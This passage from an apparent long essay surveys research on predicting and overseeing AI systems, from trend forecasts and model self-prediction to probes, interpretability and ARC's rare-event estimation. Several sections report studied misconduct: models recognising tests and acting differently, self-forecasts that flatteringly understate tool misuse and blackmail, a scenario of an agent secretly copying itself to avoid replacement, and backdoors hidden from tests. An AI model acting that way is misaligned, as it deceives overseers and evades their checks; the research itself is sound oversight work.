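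A reviewer can't simply discard the tests that a model recognised, because researchers mostly detect recognition from what the model writes, and it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognition also doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, since it might act the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. Counting the remarks in which a model suspects a test can't show whether its behaviour changed. Researchers would need to vary how realistic a test looks while keeping the task the same, and see whether the failure rate changes.

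If a model cannot tell the two situations apart, the problem largely disappears. Tests built from real customers' jobs help with this, and so does monitoring after release. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method for such monitoring, but it comes too late to prevent the first failure.

### Extrapolating from earlier models

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so forecasts about future models usually extend a trend from earlier ones. One such trend is in *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, using text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February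 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Extending the old line from February to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the new line gives a fall of about 0.12. The old forecast had looked safe because progress had been steady for more than three years.

The pseudonymous forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for the jump, that two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect at once after OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining. If so, someone who knew the company's history might have expected a jump, but the curve alone gave no reason to expect one. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

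Whether a trend has broken can also depend on the measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why two capability indices don't show the break seen in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, the pieces of text they produce one after another. Epoch AI, a research group, compared four measures around the time models began to write out their reasoning before answering. It found no acceleration in one, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

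A constant doubling time for METR's *time horizon* doesn't imply constant progress on harder tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

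Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An overseer who forecast o3's loss perfectly but assumed the model would perform like GPT-4o would have badly underestimated it.

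## Whether language models can predict themselves

When a language model predicts itself, the predictor and the target have the same size, speed and skill, so self-prediction is the natural test of whether a system can predict its equal. It would also help an overseer with situations that are too expensive or too dangerous to stage as tests. For example, a reviewer might prefer to ask the coding agent what it would do with a customer database instead of giving it access to one.

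In *self-prediction*, a model forecasts its own behaviour on an input it has not yet answered. Without that condition the task is trivial, because a model could forecast whether its next story will mention a dog by writing the story and checking. This works for the same reason that a copy started early can predict the original, and it takes as much computation as the behaviour itself.

Asking a model for its exact answer in advance is no better as a test. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) point out that a model asked "What would your output be, given this prompt?" can ignore the question and just answer the prompt. They therefore ask the model to forecast a property of its answer, such as the second character, without writing out any reasoning first. They also collect the forecast and the behaviour in separate conversations. A model that could see its forecast before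 acting could contradict it, as the targets in the diagonal argument do.

### What an outsider could also work out

A model can predict itself correctly without self-knowledge. It may predict that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 will be 6, but any other capable model would predict the same. *Privileged access* is information a model has about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks. To test for it, researchers must give an outsider the same evidence about the model and ask it the same questions.

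In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) also require introspection to be more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model could otherwise run it and learn everything about its behaviour.

The paper illustrates the definition with a sleeping person whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but anyone else in the room could do the same. The paper's experiment tests whether models can report their temperature setting, which controls how randomly they pick words. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their own setting was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked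 for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no more accurate about themselves than other models were about them, and none did better than guessing.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

Binder and colleagues got much better results by *finetuning*, or training an existing model further on a particular kind of example. Before finetuning, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to each type of question. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples. Each example asked about a property of the model's answer to a hypothetical prompt and gave the correct response, based on the model's real answer. The tests asked about the same properties but used different sets of prompts. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

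To check for privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Target | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it was 17 points less accurate than Llama at predicting Llama's behavior. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

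The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal picks "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time. The training examples included the most likely property, here "a", but not its probability. Even so, on a task with lists of animals, training cut the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training GPT-4o on Llama's answers cut the error only to 21.3.

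In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by finetuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training on questions about itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

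Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and a question about the second character of the continuation, a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then extract the "u". They did not test this directly, but it would explain why the trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response.

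A model produces each token with one *forward pass*, a single run of the input through the whole network. Writing a 500-token review takes 500 passes, each of which depends on the tokens before it. If the model must forecast the review's sentiment immediately, before writing it, it has only about one pass, and so far less computing time than the process it is predicting. It can succeed only if there is a shortcut, and there may not be one.

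The advantage also vanished when Llama and GPT-4o each learned to predict whether Llama would change an answer after the user asked "Are you sure?", a short behaviour that overseers do care about. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Similar models predict each other better

Llama and GPT-4o had different developers and different training data. Llama may have predicted itself better only because no other model in the experiment was as similar to it. A fairer test would compare how well a model predicts itself with how well a nearly identical model predicts it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) made this comparison using 21 open models, including several that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

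The researchers took pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce. They then asked each model which sentence was better. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have tracked its own probabilities more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict, and the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.25. The results were the same when the models chose the next word of a text, including in random strings of words, where there was no right answer and general knowledge of English was little help.

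These models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues, whose models also did badly before training. But it leaves open another explanation for their 17-point gap, because none of the other models they used to predict Llama, including GPT-4o, was nearly identical to it.

### Forecasting conduct

A reviewer needs to know how often an agent will lie, give in to pressure or misuse a tool, but rarely needs to know the second character of its answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested forecasts of how models behave on nine evaluations. These cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, choosing a wrong answer for extra points, misusing tools, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, passing customers on to a human, and serious misconduct such as blackmail. The 12 model entries came from six developers.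 Six entries were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on a different one. The model forecasts the rate for each subject, and its score is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means the forecasts don't help distinguish risky subjects from safe ones. The table gives the average score over all evaluations and models.

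| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the target's behaviour |
|---|---|
| *Given a description of the situation* | |
| The target, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The target, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| *Given the target's measured rates in other conditions* | |
| The target, asked about itself | 0.19 |
| A separate model acting as analyst | 0.28 |
| *Given the exact test items* | |
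| The target, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The target, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| *Without asking any model* | |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

When models had only a description to go on, their forecasts about themselves were nearly useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, forecast that it would never give in to a user on any subject. More information helped, but it helped an outsider at least as much. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so forecasts were not detectably worse when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". The 0.35 comes from averaging the answers of several models, which reduces noise, so it is less surprising than it looks. Without this averaging, the answers of a model given the exact items correlated at 0.27 with its own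 behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

The 0.53 comes from measuring other models on the same conditions, so Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much a model could know about itself in particular, not as a threshold that self-prediction has to beat. On factual knowledge, models mostly find the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to one model. On the airline evaluation, where customers press an agent to break the rules, the share is about 97%. There, predictions from other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09, and the model's own forecast from the exact items reached only 0.11. Self-knowledge would have been most valuable in this evaluation, but the models showed almost none. However, the test had only seven conditions, and the model saw only the start of a long conversation.

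A model's honest answer about what it would do in a situation could be a poor forecast of what it does as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares two versions of the same situation. In the questionnaire, a short text tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. In the agent's version, the news is in a cheerful email about an upgrade, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody mentions copying. The agent must notice the email, work out what it implies and think of copying itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that the question is still open.

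Correlations also can't measure the accuracy of forecasts about behaviour that never varies. GPT-5.5 never chose the forbidden tool in any condition of the tool-misuse test, so there was no variation to predict, and Blandfort and Pawar left those results out. A forecast of "never" would have been right, but possibly only during testing, because Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether the models recognised the tests.

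The larger models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at forecasting from a description. The difference was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement remains possible.

### A flattering bias

Models consistently made more favorable forecasts when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their forecasts for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their forecasts for themselves were higher.

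The bias was largest for tool misuse, where forecasts from a description were 42 points too low on average. Every first-person question about tool misuse produced a nearly constant denial, but answers to the question about agents in general still distinguished riskier situations from safer ones. For the blackmail scenarios, the models forecast a rate of almost exactly zero even when given the complete set of emails.

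Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the models had accurate forecasts but declined to give them, using a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model reports only how many items on a list it would do, not which ones, and the researchers work out the rate for the sensitive item by comparing the counts for lists with and without it. The resulting forecasts had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. This makes simple reluctance less likely, although the study can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

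### Training that changes the behaviour it describes

If models lack knowledge of their own conduct, developers could try to teach it to them. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned each of four models on records of how often it answered "yes" to various families of questions. The models became much better at predicting this tendency, but the training also changed it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the measured tendency shifted by 0.27, and the trained model's predictions partly described its behavior before training. In Gemma 4 31B, the shift was only 0.05.

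A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that would shift the behaviour again, much as the traffic forecast changed the traffic. Repeating the process works if the shifts shrink until the description and the behaviour agree. For Gemma, the two nearly agreed after one round.

Finetuning can also make a model look more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. On the demographic-bias evaluation, the correlation for Llama's self-forecasts rose by 0.22 after finetuning. But the correlation between Llama's behaviour and the average of other models also rose by 0.13, so only the remaining 0.09 could reflect new knowledge about Llama in particular.

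Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found conditions under which a model's descriptions of itself stay accurate as its behaviour changes. They gave Qwen3-8B exam questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A", and trained it to explain how its answer would change without the hint. The training explanations all described the model as it was before this training. The training also penalised changes from the model's original answers, though the answers still changed a little.

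When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time, even though no training example had described it. The figure was 82% for judging who was in the wrong in a personal story, and 63% for refusing requests from users with a stated role. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

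Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanations in the hint task follow its behaviour only if at least about 70% of the training explanations are true of the model as it currently is. The training explanations can come from a different model. Llama's correct explanations agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. When Qwen was trained only on explanations from Llama, its explanations still described Qwen better than they described Llama, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

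The effect also extended to new behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen to answer nonsense questions without giving it explanations of the answers, and it then explained those answers correctly 90.5% of the time. These results are better than Blandfort and Pawar's, but the task is easier because the model explains the effect of one known cue on one answer, and each model was trained on only one type of cue.

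### Explanations as forecasts

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so training didn't change the model being explained. In a similar test with hints, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of removing the hint exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training and 8.9% for Qwen without the training. The predictor is a retrained copy, so the frozen model isn't strictly predicting itself, but this may be just as good for an overseer.

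Another of their tests supports the objection about similar models. Explainer models described what kind of text makes a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B respond, and a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 and its older relative Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, a difference well within the error. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Li and colleagues conclude that the best explainers are those whose internal activity most resembles the target's. If so, the target shares its advantage with its close relatives.

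Models that have had no such training also explain their decisions, and their explanations carry some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models cases such as a patient's details, and each model decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted its decision about a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. If *A* is the accuracy of these predictions, the score is

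$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

The score is the share of mistakes that the explanation removes. For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, the score is 5/25, or 20%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11% and 37%.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation of its decision with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The score fell in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The replacement explanations were therefore about 90% as useful as the model's own. Explanations from another model in the same family might have been even more useful.

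Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. A reviewer who believed the stated principle would have confidently predicted the wrong choice.

The study covers yes-or-no decisions on short descriptions, and the models had no incentive to hide how they decided. An agent with such an incentive might explain its decisions very differently.

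### Whether accurate reports show self-monitoring

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even real privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense, which also requires *second-order computation*. This means that the model represents something about its own internal states and doesn't merely use them. Every answer a model gives depends on its internal states, including its opinion of a film, but giving that opinion isn't introspection. By this standard, Binder and colleagues' result could show privileged access without self-monitoring, because a model that simulates its own answer is only doing its usual computation and then reading off a letter.

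Some experiments fail even the weaker test. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal states. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words did as well or better. When they switched to labels that could not be inferred from the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label.

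Singh and colleagues also re-examined a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had injected a concept into their internal activity. They could not test those models, but they got a similar result with two open models. They then added trials without an injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. The two models often reported an injection in these trials too. Given a choice between "altered prompt" and "altered thoughts", the models did not reliably tell the two apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

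A reviewer who wants a forecast can ignore second-order computation as long as the forecasts are accurate. It matters more when the reviewer must rely on a report in an untested situation. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity passes a threshold. The rule could be very accurate in experiments that inject concepts, but it would print the same report if an odd prompt, rather than an injected concept, pushed the quantity past the threshold.

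### One answer and a pattern of conduct

Differences in training and task help reconcile the successes and failures. Binder, Li and Guo and their colleagues all trained their models for the task and asked them to predict a single short answer to an input they could see. The models that failed Song and colleagues' near-twin test had no such training. Most of Blandfort and Pawar's models had none either, and they also had to predict a rate over many situations.

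Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models to separate the effects of training and task. They then tested the models on predicting properties of single answers and on forecasting their own behavior. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while the correlation for its behavior forecasts went from 0.18 to 0.19. In Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, and the correlation went from 0.13 to 0.20. Training made these models much better at predicting single answers but little or no better at predicting how they tend to behave.

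They hypothesise that a model computes its next answer in the same forward pass that produces the forecast, so training only needs to connect the two. No single pass contains the rate at which the model lies across a hundred situations, so they suggest that training can only add a memorised fact, which stays tied to the situations in the training data. This hypothesis is consistent with the failures Binder and colleagues found on stories and reviews, where a single pass doesn't contain the answer either.

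Models' predictions are limited by the descriptions they are given as well as by poor self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar also had a model invent scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how the targets behaved in them. The targets' behaviour in these scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with their behaviour on the real evaluations. A model that simulated itself perfectly in the invented scenarios would have predicted no better, because behaviour depends on details that the descriptions leave out.

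The coding agent has both problems. Its behaviour over a long job depends on thousands of forward passes and on files and messages it hasn't seen yet. It could predict its behaviour more accurately by doing the job in a realistic copy of the company's systems and reporting what it did, but the reviewer would then be running a test rather than asking for a prediction.

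## Whether access to a system's internals makes it predictable

So far the reviewer has only tested the coding agent or asked it questions. The agent's developers also have its full program, which for a neural network means the code and every parameter. They can run a copy and read the intermediate numbers it computes. They can also try to work out how the agent responds to a whole range of inputs without running it on any of them. Because this analysis never runs the agent on a test, the agent has no chance to recognise one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, studies models' internals partly for this reason.

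Someone can have a program's full code and still not know what it will do. For example, every line of the repeated scrambling function from the first section is visible, but nobody can state its final value without running it. A programmer can at least see from that code that it never deletes a file, whereas nobody can learn that kind of thing by reading a list of a trillion parameters.

### Proving a property for every input

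Many networks use *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU is active when its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input, and otherwise it outputs 0. Once we know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find the largest output that the formula allows. But different inputs activate different units.

Take a network with one input *x* and two units:

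$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

To prove that *y* never exceeds 1, we can check every combination of active and inactive units.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | *x* ≤ 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 < *x* ≤ 1 | *x* |
| active | active | *x* > 1 | *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 |
| inactive | active | none | – |

The property holds in every possible case, so it holds for every input, including those nobody has tried. But each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Many combinations are impossible, like the last row of the table, but finding them is part of the work.

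Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is *NP-complete* even for simple properties. It is easy to check whether a given input violates the property, but nobody knows a method that always finds a violating input quickly when one exists. The problem is hard because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. A network can therefore encode a logic puzzle with any number of unknowns, so a fast method for all networks would also solve all those puzzles quickly.

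This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues' program first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring the on/off conditions, and splits into cases only when it has to. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how they used it to prove properties of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. For example, they proved that small changes to certain inputs would not alter the network's advice to the aircraft.

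Even a small language model has several hundred thousand comparable units. The method also needs a property that can be written as linear limits on the network's inputs and outputs, and "leaves the customer database intact" is not such a property.

Analysis is harder still if someone designed the network to resist it. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find. A researcher at ARC makes a related point about *obfuscation*, rewriting a program so that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. Most cryptographers believe this is possible for any program, including a neural network. An overseer with obfuscated parameters would learn no more than one who could only run the model.

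ARC proposes watching training and recording structure as it forms. A company could do this with its own agent, but a customer who downloads a finished one could not. Neither the theorem nor the argument about obfuscation shows that ordinary training produces networks this hard to analyse.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC aims for good estimates rather than proofs. A *heuristic argument* estimates a number using simple assumptions, such as that two events are independent, unless there is a known reason not to. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each holds on one input in a million, and they are independent, all three hold on one input in 10<sup>18</sup>. Measuring that rate by sampling would take roughly 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but estimating the three rates separately and multiplying them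 would take only about 3 million.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate.

Much weaker dependence can also matter. Suppose the last layer of a network adds up 10,000 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network does something dangerous if the sum exceeds 500. If the numbers are independent, the sum is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The threshold is then five standard deviations above the average, so the network does something dangerous on about one input in 3.5 million.

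Now suppose that each pair of numbers has a small correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *n* such numbers is

$$n + n(n-1)\rho.$$

With ρ = 0.0001, the variance roughly doubles and the standard deviation rises to 141. If the sum is still roughly normal, the danger now arises on about one input in 5,000, or 700 times as often. Detecting such a correlation by watching one pair would take something like 100 million runs, but there are almost 50 million pairs, and their effects add up. Someone who could calculate the correlations from the parameters would get the right answer without running the network.

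In this case a reviewer could also have run the network a few hundred times, noticed that the sum varied more than expected, and extrapolated. Both approaches fail if the network contains a hidden switch, such as one that sets all 10,000 numbers to +1 on one input in 100,000. A few hundred runs will almost certainly miss it. The switch raises the variance by only about 10%, so the calculation from correlations gives a danger rate of about one in 1.1 million, less than a tenth of the true rate. A more accurate estimate requires information about the switch.

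### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC conjectures that whenever a network behaves in a way that is extremely unlikely according to a heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason for the behavior, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. ARC calls this the *no-coincidence principle*.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 on about 49% of them, where a simple heuristic predicts 50%. If all 2<sup>100</sup> outputs were like independent coin tosses, a gap of one percentage point would be essentially impossible. One possible explanation is that only the first ten inputs affect the output. Then there are only 1,024 cases, and 49% is an ordinary result for 1,024 coin tosses. An estimator given the advice that only those ten inputs matter can check every case and get the exact answer.

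The advice doesn't have to make sense to a person. ARC expects that a full explanation of a network could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, so it wants an algorithm to read the explanation and produce the estimate. A bounded overseer would then have to trust the algorithm rather than understand the network. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

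This is the least developed part of the programme. The ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of such structure.

### Random networks

Networks with random parameters are a natural place to start because training has not yet put any structure into them. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks over random inputs by tracking *cumulants*, a family of statistics that begins with averages and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how three or more quantities vary together in ways that a normal distribution would not allow. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn until it reaches the output.

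Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of units per layer). The result holds when the required accuracy is high enough and the units are ReLU-like but follow a polynomial formula. In experiments with actual ReLUs, the algorithm was also far better than sampling at estimating how often rare events occur. For events that occur on roughly one input in 570,000, its typical error was under 30% with about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, in which sampling would almost certainly have recorded no such event.

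The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. In 2026 ARC ran a public contest to improve on its methods, and two contestants' write-ups extend the comparison. *A technique census of Phase 1* surveys the published entries for networks with 32 layers, and *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, covers wider networks with 16 layers.

| Width | Layers | Comparison for the same computation |
|---|---|---|
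| 256 | 2 | Cumulants about 1,000 times better |
| 256 | 4 | Cumulants 10 to 100 times better |
| 256 | 8 | Sampling beats the fourth-order version |
| 256 | 32 | Sampling wins among published entries |
| 1,024 | 16 | Cumulants about 200 times better |

The last row makes sense when one compares depth with width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)<sup>*K*</sup>, where *L* is the number of layers, *n* the width and *K* the highest order of cumulant tracked. With *K* = 3, this bound is 512 times lower for the network with 16 layers and width 1,024 than for the one with 32 layers and width 256. The survey of the 32-layer entries is incomplete because the contestants at the top of the leaderboard had not published their methods.

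These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The cumulant method often takes longer to run than sampling because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes, nobody has seriously optimised it for real hardware.

### Trained networks

Random networks do nothing useful, so nobody needs to predict their behavior. The method works on them because their high-order cumulants are usually small enough for the algorithm to ignore. Training can make particular cumulants large, much as the switch did by turning on all 10,000 numbers together. ARC hopes that advice gathered during training will identify which cumulants to track. For now, it says that good estimates are hard to get for even tiny trained networks.

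The full conjecture is very ambitious. Wu and colleagues point out that it implies someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies.

Experiments on small language models have had more modest results. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output. One fits a distribution to the model's scores for its possible outputs and extrapolates. The other, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that lead to the rare output and then corrects for having oversampled them. Both beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling did better, but it still requires running the model.

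*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines a method of the first type, for tokens that appear between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. The method splits the model's internal activity into a part that makes the rare token more likely and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. Combining them this way is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, so the estimate can be biased.

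Even a perfect estimator would need a precise definition of the behaviour in question. ARC's plan uses a detector that flags outputs as catastrophic, and ARC accepts that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. In that case, a low estimate would mean only that the detector will rarely flag an output.

### Probes that forecast an answer

An overseer who runs part of a system's computation can often predict the rest. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions and had it write an explanation before answering. They recorded its internal activity at the last token of each question, after 18 of its 32 layers, and trained a *probe*, a simple linear formula, to predict the answer the model would choose. The probe takes 4,096 numbers as input and can be much simpler than the 8-billion-parameter model because it starts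 from what the model has already computed.

The probe's accuracy varied a lot between sets of questions, so Ashok and May had it make a forecast only when its confidence was above a threshold. They chose a threshold above which it had been right at least 90% of the time on separate questions. On average, it made forecasts for 37% of the multiple-choice questions.

Other probes forecast behaviour closer to what an overseer cares about. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, a probe made confident forecasts of whether the model would refuse in 83% of cases, and was right more than 90% of the time. Forecasts of whether the model would decline to answer unanswerable questions were confident in 44% of cases on one set of questions and only about 15% on another. Forecasts of whether the model would give a low-confidence answer were typically confident in about 4% of cases.

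Forecasts were slightly less accurate when the model went on to write more, with a correlation of about −0.06 between accuracy and output length. Most of these outputs were short explanations, so the effect could be much larger for an agent that works for hours.

The probes also failed to predict whether an answer would be wrong. A probe can find signs that the model will choose B, but if the model has no information showing that B is wrong, its internal activity may contain no sign of the mistake. A reviewer could therefore use a probe to predict a refusal or perhaps a deliberate lie, but not an unintentional error.

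The 90% target also depends on new inputs resembling those used to set the threshold, and it is far too low for rare harms. If the coding agent does harm on one job in 10,000, a probe that wrongly flags 10% of harmless jobs will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful job.

### From mechanisms to forecasts

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. If researchers found the mechanism that determines whether the coding agent asks for permission, they might be able to predict what it would do in an untested situation. They would have to assume that the mechanism they identified using other inputs still controls the agent's behaviour there.

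Recent reviews of the field give reasons for caution about such steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers have no general logic for deriving formal claims about mechanisms from their results, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey, states that people keep building more powerful systems without fully understanding how they will behave in unfamiliar situations. The rare-event estimates by Wu and colleagues forecast behaviour too rare to sample much more precisely, but they apply to untrained networks.

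To test convincingly whether knowing a trained agent's mechanism helps predict its behaviour, researchers would have to write down a forecast based on the mechanism before running the agent in a new situation. They would also need a forecast from someone who had seen only the agent's past behaviour. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, knowing the mechanism would not have improved the prediction.

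## Checking the answers of a stronger system

A reviewer who cannot predict what the coding agent will write can still check the program once it is written. This helps only if checking an answer takes less skill or less computation than producing it. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that checking takes far less computation.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose the agent multiplies two large square matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, and returns the product *C*. The reviewer could redo the multiplication, but in the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that takes much less computation. The reviewer picks a column *r* of random 0s and 1s, multiplies *B* by *r*, and then multiplies *A* by the result. If *C* is correct, the final column always equals *C* times *r*.

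For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

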